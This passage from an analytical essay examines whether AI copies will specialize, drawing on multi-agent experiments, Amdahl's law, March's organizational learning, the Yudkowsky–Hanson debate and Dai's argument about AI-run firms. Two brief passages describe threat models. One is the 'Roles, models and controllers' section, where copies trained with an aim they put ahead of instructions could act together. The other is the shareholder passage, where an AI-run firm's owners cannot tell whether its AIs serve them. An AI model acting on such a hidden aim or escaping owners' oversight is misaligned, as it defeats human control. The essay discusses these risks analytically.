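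10 × 100,000 + 100 × 20,000 = 3 million tokens.

If every step goes to a copy that has not seen the file, the total is 100 × 120,000 = 12 million. Each copy should therefore stay with its own lawsuit, even though all ten are equally good lawyers. Developers can reduce the difference by saving what a model has computed from a long text and loading it into another copy, whereas an ant cannot hand over its surroundings to another ant.

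### Predicting when agents will specialize

Shared tools and narrow spaces also affect how identical workers should divide a job. Mieczkowski and her co-authors studied this in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025). They started from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for how much faster a job goes when several processors share it. If a share *p* of the job can be split among N workers and the rest cannot, the job goes faster by a factor of

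S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

With *p* at one half, even a million workers cannot quite double the speed.

The same reasoning works for a job with several stages. If stage *i* takes up a share f_i of the time and at most c_i workers can do it at once, then N generalists who each try to do the whole job can speed it up by at most

S = 1 / (f_1/min(N, c_1) + f_2/min(N, c_2) + … + f_m/min(N, c_m)).

Two cooks are making soup, and each bowl needs a pot for half the time it takes to make. With two pots, each cook can work independently, and S is 2. With only one pot, S is 1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5/1), or about 1.3, because one cook often has to wait for the other. The cooks may then do better if one fetches ingredients while the other looks after the pot. The paper predicts that agents will specialize more when S is low.

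The researchers tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together in awkward kitchens. They generated 3,200 combinations of kitchen and recipe and trained two agents to cooperate in each. Then they measured how differently the agents spent their time, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of tasks) to 1 (no tasks in common).

Most pairs ended up near one end of the scale, with about 49% scoring above 0.9 and 22% below 0.1. As predicted, agents specialized less when kitchens had more pots, and more when kitchens had narrow passages or complicated recipes. S and specialization were moderately correlated (−0.49). A simple classifier based on the prediction correctly told specialists from generalists 74% of the time, but its generalist predictions were right less than half the time.

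Agents in large kitchens specialized more, even after the researchers accounted for pots and passages. To remove the effect of size, they ran a second experiment with 144 combinations, all on a five-by-five grid. The share of specialist pairs fell from 75% to 58%, the correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier was right 91% of the time.

A third experiment kept the kitchen the same size but increased the number of different situations the agents could meet. The agents specialized more as this number grew. The researchers think this happens because learning one part of the job is easier than learning all of it, so agents settle for specialist strategies even where generalists would have done better. The experiments are useful for testing premise 5 because they contain both kinds of specialization. If the agents could copy skills, the specialization that comes from difficult learning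 should disappear, while any that comes from having only one pot should remain.

The formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, and it does not cover generalists who take turns at different stages instead of each making a whole soup. Two fully skilled cooks could share a pot by swapping jobs every hour, and they would count as specialists at any moment but as generalists over the day. Sharing a kitchen is a reason for them to have different roles, but not to forget how to do each other's jobs.

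### Teams of identical language models

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) studied programming agents instead of simulated cooks. Teams of one to five agents worked on projects with 20 parts, such as building a library of mathematical functions. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Nearly all the parts were independent in some projects, while in others most had to be done in order.

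Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on how much a team can speed up each kind of project. For five agents, the limit is about 3.6 times the speed of one agent if 90% of the work can be split, and about 1.2 times if only 20% can. Consistent with this, the teams gained the most speed on independent parts and almost none on sequential ones, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams often fell well short of the limit.

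When the researchers assigned each agent a role in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own roles, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work, and started on parts that depended on other parts nobody had written yet. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

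These agents had the same skills, so the whole benefit came from knowing who was supposed to do what. But with fixed roles, if one agent was slow, the others had to wait for it. The typical wait was 2.6 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up whatever was unfinished. Agents could pick up each other's work only because any of them could do any part. In a team whose members had different skills, a slow specialist would hold up everybody who needed its work.

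Teams can also use a lot of computation for a small gain in speed. On sequential projects with assigned roles, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. An owner who can wait a little longer would do better to give such a project to one copy.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Dividing up a known job is different from solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve. In their interview, Patel asked Sutskever about the popular idea of a million copies of Sutskever doing AI research in a data centre. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". He was not sure how much more he would get done with copies of himself.

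*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* shows that the value of differences between agents depends on how their efforts combine into a result. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks. If the score on each task is the sum of their efforts, specializing makes no difference. If only the greater effort on each task counts, two agents who both split their effort equally score 0.5 on each task, while two who choose different tasks score 1 on each. Research often resembles the second case, because running the same failed experiment twice adds little.

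Copies could avoid this by agreeing to try different things, which again requires only different roles. Shared errors of judgment are harder to avoid. Suppose several advisers estimate the same quantity, and each one's error has a variance of 1. The formula for averaging specialists' weight changes in a merge also applies to averaging these estimates, so the more strongly the errors are correlated, the less averaging helps. Averaging the estimates of sixteen copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.81, and no number of copies would bring it below 0.8. Averaging those of two equally good advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 0.65. Unlike the examples of the lawsuit and the pot, this one gives advisers a reason to have learned different things, because copies with the same training are likely to have the same blind spots.

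Models from different companies may share them too. Patel remarked on how similar language models are, even when rival companies make them. Sutskever thinks this is because companies use much the same data for the first and broadest stage of training. He thinks differences begin to appear in the later stages, where each company designs its own reinforcement learning.

### When sharing everything makes a group worse

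Free transfer of skills could remove useful differences. The organization theorist James March made the classic argument for this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which distinguishes exploitation (using and refining what already works) from exploration (trying things that may turn out worse).

In March's simulation, the world consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. An organization has 50 members, who begin with a random mixture of true beliefs, false beliefs and no opinion. It also has an official set of beliefs, which March calls the code. In each period, members may adopt beliefs from the code, and the code may be updated to match the majority view of the members who currently hold more true beliefs than it contains.

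The organization usually ends up knowing more if its members learn from the code slowly. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact and ten members are right. If each member has a 90% chance of adopting the error in each period, only one is likely to still be right after the first. If the chance is 10%, about nine are still right after one period and six after five, so the code has much longer to learn from them. Fast learning makes everyone agree sooner, including about things that are false. March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners could do better than a group in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed.

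David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, studied who learns from whom. They simulated 100 agents working on a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices, or about a million possible solutions. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so an agent could reach a solution that no single change would improve, even though much better ones existed. In each round, an agent looked at its neighbours' solutions and copied the best one if it was better than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped.

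The group improved quickly when every agent could see every other, but it soon settled on one good solution. When each agent could see only a few neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, and agents elsewhere kept working on different ones. These less connected groups did worse at first but ended up doing better than the fully connected ones.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar trade-off among simulated scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). The scientists know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is slightly better or worse. Each tests whichever treatment currently looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

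Bad luck can mislead such a community permanently. Suppose the new treatment cures 50.1% of patients and the old one 50%. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the new treatment has about a 46% chance of curing fewer than 500. If everyone hears about a few unlucky trials at once, they may all give up on the new treatment, and then nobody produces the evidence that would show their mistake. In Zollman's simulations, scientists arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two others, reached the truth more often, but more slowly, than scientists who all heard from one another.

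Taken together, these models count against the AI firm in Patel's essay, which instantly spreads every idea to every copy. But later work has found that the benefit of limited communication is easy to lose:

- Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers. The ring had a clear advantage only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small trials and treatments that were nearly equal. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as reliable and much faster.
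- Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, had groups of 16 people search for a hidden peak in an online game. Better-connected groups did better, even though the researchers had designed a problem that was supposed to favour poorly connected ones.
- Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance*, found that the result depends on how people copy. Sparse networks won when agents copied the best solution they could see, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. Well-connected networks won when agents copied the most common one.

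A large population of AI copies looks more like the easy cases in the first of these studies, because a million copies can run many trials. Full sharing is therefore unlikely to do much harm on questions they can test quickly and cheaply. It is more dangerous when each test takes years or a lot of money, as with a new drug or reactor design, because a few early failures could lead every copy to abandon a good idea.

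What the copies share also matters. A firm could send all of them the results of every experiment without making them draw the same conclusions. In March's model, the damage comes from members adopting the beliefs in the organizational code. Transferring a skill such as statistics would not do this, but transferring a complete set of weights would pass on the original's judgment about which ideas are promising.

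### Diverse and identical AI teams

Experiments with language models support the case for differences between agents, though less strongly than their headline results suggest. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The agents either voted on an answer or debated it for four rounds. They ran on three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and some had personas, meaning instructions such as "answer as an expert mathematician".

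The table shows the best average accuracy that each kind of team reached by voting, at any size.

| Team | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 65.5 |
| Same model, different personas | 66.0 |
| Different models, same instructions | 71.5 |
| Different models, different personas | 76.9 |

Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3%. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at around four members.

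Yang and colleagues explain this by counting "effective channels", or independent sources of evidence. If each new channel has a probability α of supplying a piece of missing evidence, then in their model the share of the uncertainty left after K channels is at most

(1 − α)^K.

If α is one half, two channels leave at most a quarter of the uncertainty, and four leave at most a sixteenth. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way count as one channel, so they can leave as much as half of it.

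The researchers estimated the number of channels from how similar the agents' written answers were. On a set of science questions, teams of identical agents had about 1.2 effective channels and the most diverse teams had only about 1.5, while accuracy rose from 81% to 87.5%. Using different models therefore helped, but by this measure the models were still far from independent. The measure is imperfect because two agents can express the same reasoning in different words.

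The comparison may also understate how well identical teams can do. Their scores are averages over all three models, so a team that used the best model for every agent might have scored above 65%. A mixed team can beat that average partly because it includes the best model. All three models are much smaller than today's leading systems.

More capable models seem to benefit less from working in teams. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing a team, with the same tools and amount of computation. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. If that agent performed above a certain level, adding more agents was unlikely to improve the result. On two further benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of cases.

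This weakens the case for teams on tasks that a single model can nearly solve, because a second opinion has few mistakes left to correct. It applies less to open research problems, where any single agent starts out doing badly. Kim and colleagues treat the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a general law. Their full statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in performance.

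### Making differences on purpose

The easiest way for an owner to make copies differ is to give them different instructions, but the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this does little by itself, since personas added only half a point when every agent ran on the same model. Making the output more random doesn't seem promising either, and Patel thinks it just produces gibberish.

Sutskever suggests that competition could give agents a reason to specialize. If several agents work on the same problem and can see what the others are doing, each has reason to avoid approaches that others have already taken. This would lead the copies to try more of the approaches they can think of, but it would not help them find approaches that none of them think of.

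The owner could go further by training the copies differently: giving them different data, rewarding them for different things, or stopping some from receiving the others' updates for a few months. A laboratory that trains a dozen specialists before distilling them into one model already does something like this, although it does so to teach different subjects. The same procedure would work with a dozen models that hold different views on one subject.

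For a problem with a definite end, diversity is a reason for only temporary differences in skill, because the owner can keep the best answer and go back to using one model once the problem is solved. For example, a company might spend a year running 20 research groups of AIs whose training gave them different skills or beliefs, find that one group has designed a better battery, and then give that design to every copy.

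Problems without an end are different because the facts can change. When March simulated such changes, the beliefs of an organization whose members never left gradually became less accurate. Everyone had come to share the same beliefs, so no member's beliefs could be used to correct the code. A moderate flow of new recruits prevented this, even though each recruit knew less than the person they replaced. An AI company in a changing market would likewise need a constant supply of models whose answers differ from those of its main one. It could train new ones regularly and would not have to keep any of them for long.

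A company may also want to keep a mix of specialists that works well. Patel's essay suggests that firms will copy whole teams with complementary skills, much as someone might want a thousand copies of the early SpaceX team. If one model could hold all of those skills without loss, a thousand identical copies of it could fill the same roles. But if the team succeeded because its members saw problems differently, combining them into one model might erase those differences. *Coalescing Minds* expresses the opposite hope, that joining an economist's mind to a physicist's would produce ideas neither would have had alone. Nobody has yet compared the two possibilities using capable AIs.

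A company can keep some copies different without losing much output. Suppose it has 1,000 copies and uses 100 of them to try methods that currently look 5% less productive than its best one. This lowers its total output by 0.5%. If one of these methods turns out to be 2% more productive than the old best and the company switches every copy to it, the company makes up a year's lost output in about three months.

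## From less specialization to fewer independent AI systems

Premise 6 of the argument is that less specialization will lead to fewer independent AI systems. Gietelink Oldenziel's comparison makes the same inference, predicting both little specialization and a single sovereign. But an owner who replaces specialists with generalists does not change the number of owners. A company that keeps 100 of its 1,000 AI copies different from the rest still has only one independent system, because it controls them all.

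### Roles, models and controllers

The number of roles, the number of different models and the number of independent systems can all vary separately.

| Arrangement | Roles | Different models | Independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs 1,000 specialists | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| One company runs 1,000 copies of a generalist in different jobs | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 companies each use a copy of the same generalist as a bookkeeper | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
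| 1,000 companies each run their own specialist | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The bookkeepers count as 1,000 independent systems only if each company controls its copy and the copy pursues that company's aims. A company that has downloaded the weights controls its copy, but if all the companies rent the model from its developer, the developer can change or withdraw every copy at once. And if training had given the model an aim that it put ahead of its instructions, all 1,000 copies would have that aim and might act together.

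Premise 6 therefore needs a cause that links skills to control. The most likely one is dependence. A company whose AIs know only law has to buy plumbing from another company. Once its AIs can do both, it can stop buying plumbing and compete with the company that sold it. However, the plumbing company's AIs may also have learned law by then, in which case neither company has gained an advantage over the other.

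### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sharing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in December 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself quickly enough to go from unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks. Hanson expected growth to involve the whole economy. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky interpreted Hanson's view as many AIs, each better than people in its own field, trading knowledge and skills and improving together, though he admitted that he might have misunderstood it.

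Yudkowsky doubted that such narrow AIs would exist. A human ability draws on many parts of the brain working together, so he thought an AI that could replace a biologist could also learn many other jobs. He compared a mind with only one humanlike skill to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. The author of a chess program in 2008 could get a database of old games, but not another program's understanding of them. Even two AIs running the same code might form different internal concepts of an apple after seeing one, and AIs with different designs would find sharing even harder. Improvements to an AI's own code would be just as hard to pass on, so an AI that found a way to think better would keep the benefit to itself, use it to find the next improvement, and pull further ahead. Yudkowsky allowed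 that AIs might be an exception if people deliberately built them alike so that they could share.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail were among the forms that died out. He argued that AI researchers ignored compatibility because they wanted to publish papers, but that companies selling products would have good reason to adopt common standards. Groups that shared their improvements would then beat those who started from scratch on their own. In a later post, he added that leaks and shared sources would limit how far anyone got ahead.

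A small calculation shows why sharing matters so much here. Two projects start level, and one improves its AI by 10% a month while the other manages 5%. If neither can learn from the other, the leader's AI is about 3 times as capable after two years and 16 times after five. But suppose the slower project can copy each of the leader's improvements after a delay of *d* months. If the leader improves by a fraction *g* each month, its advantage then never exceeds

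(1 + g)^d,

which is about 1.8 for a delay of six months, however long the race goes on.

In this dispute, easy transfer is a reason to expect many AI systems, rather than few as in the six-premise argument.

The formula also shows that Hanson's view depends on sharing being fast enough, relative to the leader's progress, to keep rivals close. If the leader improved by 10% a week, a six-month delay would allow a roughly 12-fold advantage. At 10% a day, the advantage would be in the millions.

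### Who was right

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the debate, calls Hanson "the clear winner" on this point. AI designs have converged on neural networks, mostly transformers. Developers routinely adapt a model trained for one purpose to another, and can average two fine-tunes of the same image generator and get a sensible result. An improvement to the transformer would help with speech, text and images. The review concedes that people did all of this exchanging, because the AIs of 2023 were not independent enough to do it themselves.

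It also finds that Hanson was wrong about what AIs would share. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc, a huge database of facts and rules that people entered by hand, but modern language models don't need it.

Several readers disputed the verdict. One thought that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs. Another thought the verdict should have favored Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. A third pointed to experiments that combined language models by averaging their weights. The reply was that averaging works only for models with a common ancestor, which rules out most pairs of large language models.

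Models can now exchange more than text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) feeds one model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input, directly into another model's calculation. On coordination games and reasoning tests, this worked up to 27% better than exchanging messages in ordinary language and took less than a quarter of the computation. But the receiving model's weights stay the same, so the activations help it with the current task but it does not keep the skill.

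Separately trained AIs still cannot directly exchange what they have learned, but rivals can relearn a skill from examples, as NVIDIA did with answers from DeepSeek's model. Yudkowsky's conclusion that gains would stay local therefore does not follow. He noted that cheaper computing makes it easier to share data and repeat the learning. If repeating it becomes cheap enough, rivals can catch up without a direct exchange.

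### Sharing within one owner and between owners

Yudkowsky and Hanson were mainly concerned with sharing between rival projects, but most of the evidence for premise 3 comes from laboratories that combine their own models. These two kinds of sharing affect the number of independent systems differently, which resolves most of the apparent conflict.

In the table below, transfer within one owner is easy if the owner can combine what its AIs have learned into one model without serious loss. Transfer between owners is easy if one owner can soon get what another's AI has learned for much less than the original cost.

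| | Easy between owners | Hard between owners |
|---|---|---|
| Easy within one owner | Many owners with similar generalists | One owner, or a few, with far better generalists than the rest |
| Hard within one owner | Many owners, each with a similar collection of specialists | Many owners with different specialists, who trade |

Take ten companies, each of which has spent $2 billion training an AI in a different field.

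If both kinds of transfer are easy, every company soon has a model that can work in all ten fields. Specialization falls, but the number of independent systems doesn't necessarily fall with it. The companies don't need each other's skills, and none has better skills than the rest, so how many survive depends on other things, such as who owns the most computers.

If skills transfer easily only between AIs with the same owner, the richest company can train AIs in the other nine fields and combine all their skills in one model. A rival has to spend another $18 billion to match it, while the leader's copies keep learning from customers in every field. Premise 6 is most likely to hold in this case.

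If both kinds are hard, a company that bought the other nine would still need ten specialists. The purchase would not make its AIs more skilled, so the owners could stay separate and sell to one another, as surgeons and lawyers do. One owner might still buy the others to make coordination easier or to raise prices.

The remaining case could happen if skills interfered badly with one another in a single model while anyone could download any specialist. Each company would keep copies of all ten specialists. The models would be highly specialized, but the companies would not depend on one another for skills.

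In both cases in the top row, AIs have little need to specialize. Whether there are many owners or a few depends on whether knowledge spreads between owners.

### Nadella on a single model that learns every job

In *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Patel described something close to the top right case, in which copies of one model learn every job in the economy and pool what they learn. Later that month, Patel put much the same scenario to Sutskever, who predicted that rivals would settle into niches.

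Nadella accepted the reasoning. If only one model were that widely deployed, received all the data and learned continuously, he said, "that's game set match and you shut shop". But he did not think this was happening. In coding, he said, several models were competing and none was coming to dominate. He compared models to databases, where different types suit different uses. He expected a model to gain some advantage from its users' data, but not in every field, country and part of the market at once.

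The market for coding assistants fits his description of how things stood. According to figures quoted in the interview, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had revenue of about $500 million a year and no close competitor at the start of that period. Within a year its revenue had roughly doubled, but its market share had fallen from well over half to under a quarter. These figures are for products, however, and several products can run on the same model. GitHub Copilot offers models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

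Nadella's evidence also comes from models that did not learn continuously from all their users, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen if one did. Microsoft has an interest in there being many models, since it rents computers to the companies that make and use them. In an interview published by Latent Space (2026), Nadella still described AI as an ecosystem rather than a single model.

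Another of his reasons is that someone will always publish the weights of a fairly capable model, which anyone with good data of their own could train further. A company may do the hard work of inventing something and then find that it is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity.

The evidence from 2026 falls between the two cases in the top row of the table. Laboratories can combine a dozen of their own specialists with small average losses. Their rivals have to rely on published weights and research, and on distillation, authorized or not. These methods take time and do not transfer everything, but so far they have been enough to keep any one company from getting far ahead of all the others.

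That could change if owners became more secretive. A company that used its best model only for its own work would give rivals no answers to learn from. Ideas also commonly spread through employees, and an AI workforce would close that route. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would have no unhappy staff for competitors to hire or bribe.

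### Copies of one AI and the size of firms

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives a reason to expect fewer independent AI systems that doesn't depend on how specialized they are. Dai starts with why companies stop growing. Many industries favour large companies because they can spread their fixed costs over more output. But coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, and at some point they cancel this benefit.

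Dai attributes most of those costs to people wanting different things. Managers have to monitor workers who would rather do less, and departments hide information that might count against them. If all the workers were copies of one AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, they could ask one another and get honest answers, so the company could grow far larger. Dai sees no reason, considering efficiency alone, why copies of one AI should not run everything.

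One of the gains he mentions comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose only one company makes engines, at a cost of 20 each, and only one company makes cars, and its only cost is the engine. At a price of P, customers buy 100 − P cars. If the companies are separate, the engine maker earns the most by charging 60 per engine, and the car maker then earns the most by charging 80 per car. A merged company would supply its own engines at cost and charge 60 per car.

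| | Price of a car | Cars sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| One merged company | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The merger benefits both customers and owners because only one company now adds a markup. It would not be profitable if running the larger company added 500 in coordination costs, but it would be if copies of one AI could do that coordination for 100.

This could happen even if specialization does not decline. Dai contrasts AIs with uploads, which Carl Shulman had analysed earlier. An employer who picks the best upload for each task ends up with many different people with different values, whereas copies of one AI could each learn a different job and probably keep the same aims. Premise 6 seems natural partly because, in humans, different skills belong to different people and so nearly always come with different aims.

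### Rohin Shah's replies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but questioned several parts of it in the comments on the post. He pointed out that the argument would not apply to a collection of AI services, each optimized for its own task, because they might have conflicting aims. Specialization would then be a source of separate aims, which would support premise 6. Dai replied that competition would then push people to replace the services with one general AI. An owner might also train the specialists from one base model and try to keep their aims the same, though nobody can yet check an AI's aims reliably.

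Shah also doubted that differing aims were the main problem in large companies. In his experience, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily. Copies of an AI would still have to tell one another what they were doing. Dai answered with an idea of Hanson's, in which each division runs like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only when coordination would clearly help. A merged company organized this way should do no worse than the separate companies. Shah became more convinced that differing aims mattered most. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly but had not explained why.

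They disagreed more about politics. Shah thought existing laws would stop companies from growing so large, so the real danger was a government that used AI to escape the control of its people. Dai expected competition between countries to weaken those laws. A country that put its whole economy under one AI might grow faster, and others would have to follow or lose influence. Shah agreed that military competition would have this effect. But he noted that without it, less efficient countries do not disappear the way unprofitable companies do, so nothing reliably selects the efficient ones.

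Dai cautioned against his own argument, noting that many people in the West once supported central planning because theory suggested it would do better than markets, or because the Soviet Union seemed for a time to be succeeding.

### Profit and loss as an outside test

The history of central planning suggests another limit on the size of firms. *What fully automated firms will look like* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies exist because some work is cheaper to organize inside a firm than to buy on the market. By that reasoning, cheaper internal coordination should lead to larger firms, and AI copies that communicate almost perfectly should lead to much larger ones.

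But Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that internal planning has to be checked against some measure of success that the planners do not control. Planning may beat the market in the short run, but over longer periods a company needs the slower, unbiased evidence of whether it makes money.

Shah raised a similar worry about Hanson's divisions. If they no longer compete with outside companies, nobody learns which way of doing the job would have succeeded. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it made losses. But waste may not show up in those accounts. In the car example, the merger helps because the engine division sells at cost, so its profit is always zero. If waste raised its costs from 20 to 30, it would charge 30 and still report zero profit. An independent engine maker offering to sell at 20 would expose the waste.

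The company could set up two engine divisions and give more money to the better one, much as Patel suggests it might do with departments. It could then compare results again, but the divisions would duplicate some work. The company's leaders would still decide what counted as better, and both divisions might share mistaken assumptions if copies of one AI ran them.

The need for an outside test is a fairly good argument against a single firm running the whole economy, but a much weaker argument for having many firms, since two or three competitors in each industry might be enough to expose bad planning. Shah himself guessed that the loss would be small, and Patel expects the balance to shift towards larger firms as AI improves. A giant firm would still have the problem of conflicting aims. Its owners would find it harder than now to tell whether the firm was serving them, because the AIs running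 it would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know almost nothing.

### What trade rests on when skills are equal

Two AI systems with exactly the same skills can still gain from trade if their surroundings differ. Suppose each has 100 hours of work and needs one tonne of copper for every battery. One is next to a mine, where an hour's work yields two tonnes of copper or one battery. The other is next to a battery factory, where an hour yields one tonne of copper or two batteries. Working alone, each ends up with about 67 tonnes of copper and 67 batteries. If the first produces only copper, the second only batteries, and they exchange half their output, each ends up with 100 tonnes of copper and 100 batteries.

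The two sites would gain nothing from this exchange if they were identical. Even between different sites, the exchange stops being worthwhile once transport, negotiation and checking use up a third of the output.

Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008 about trade between AIs and people. In theory, trading with a much less productive partner can still be worthwhile, but in practice the more productive one has to explain the job and check the result, and may not trust the partner to do it. He thought a very fast AI would not spend what felt to it like a year explaining an idea to a human to get a slow and probably wrong answer. Equally skilled AIs could explain things to each other quickly, but they would still need a reason to trust each other.

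Differences in location and resources also cannot explain why there are two owners. One owner with both sites would produce the same 200 tonnes of copper and 200 batteries and move them between sites without trade. Trade between independent systems requires separate owners or separate aims. One owner might want land for a forest and another might want it for a data centre, and they could make a deal even if their AIs were identical.

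Those owners would remain independent only as long as neither could profitably take what the other had. Hanson thought that property rights and the destructiveness of conflict usually make a deal more attractive than a fight, and he expected the same among AIs. Whether a deal is more attractive depends on courts, weapons and the balance of power. Equal skills help only insofar as they keep one side from becoming much stronger than the other.
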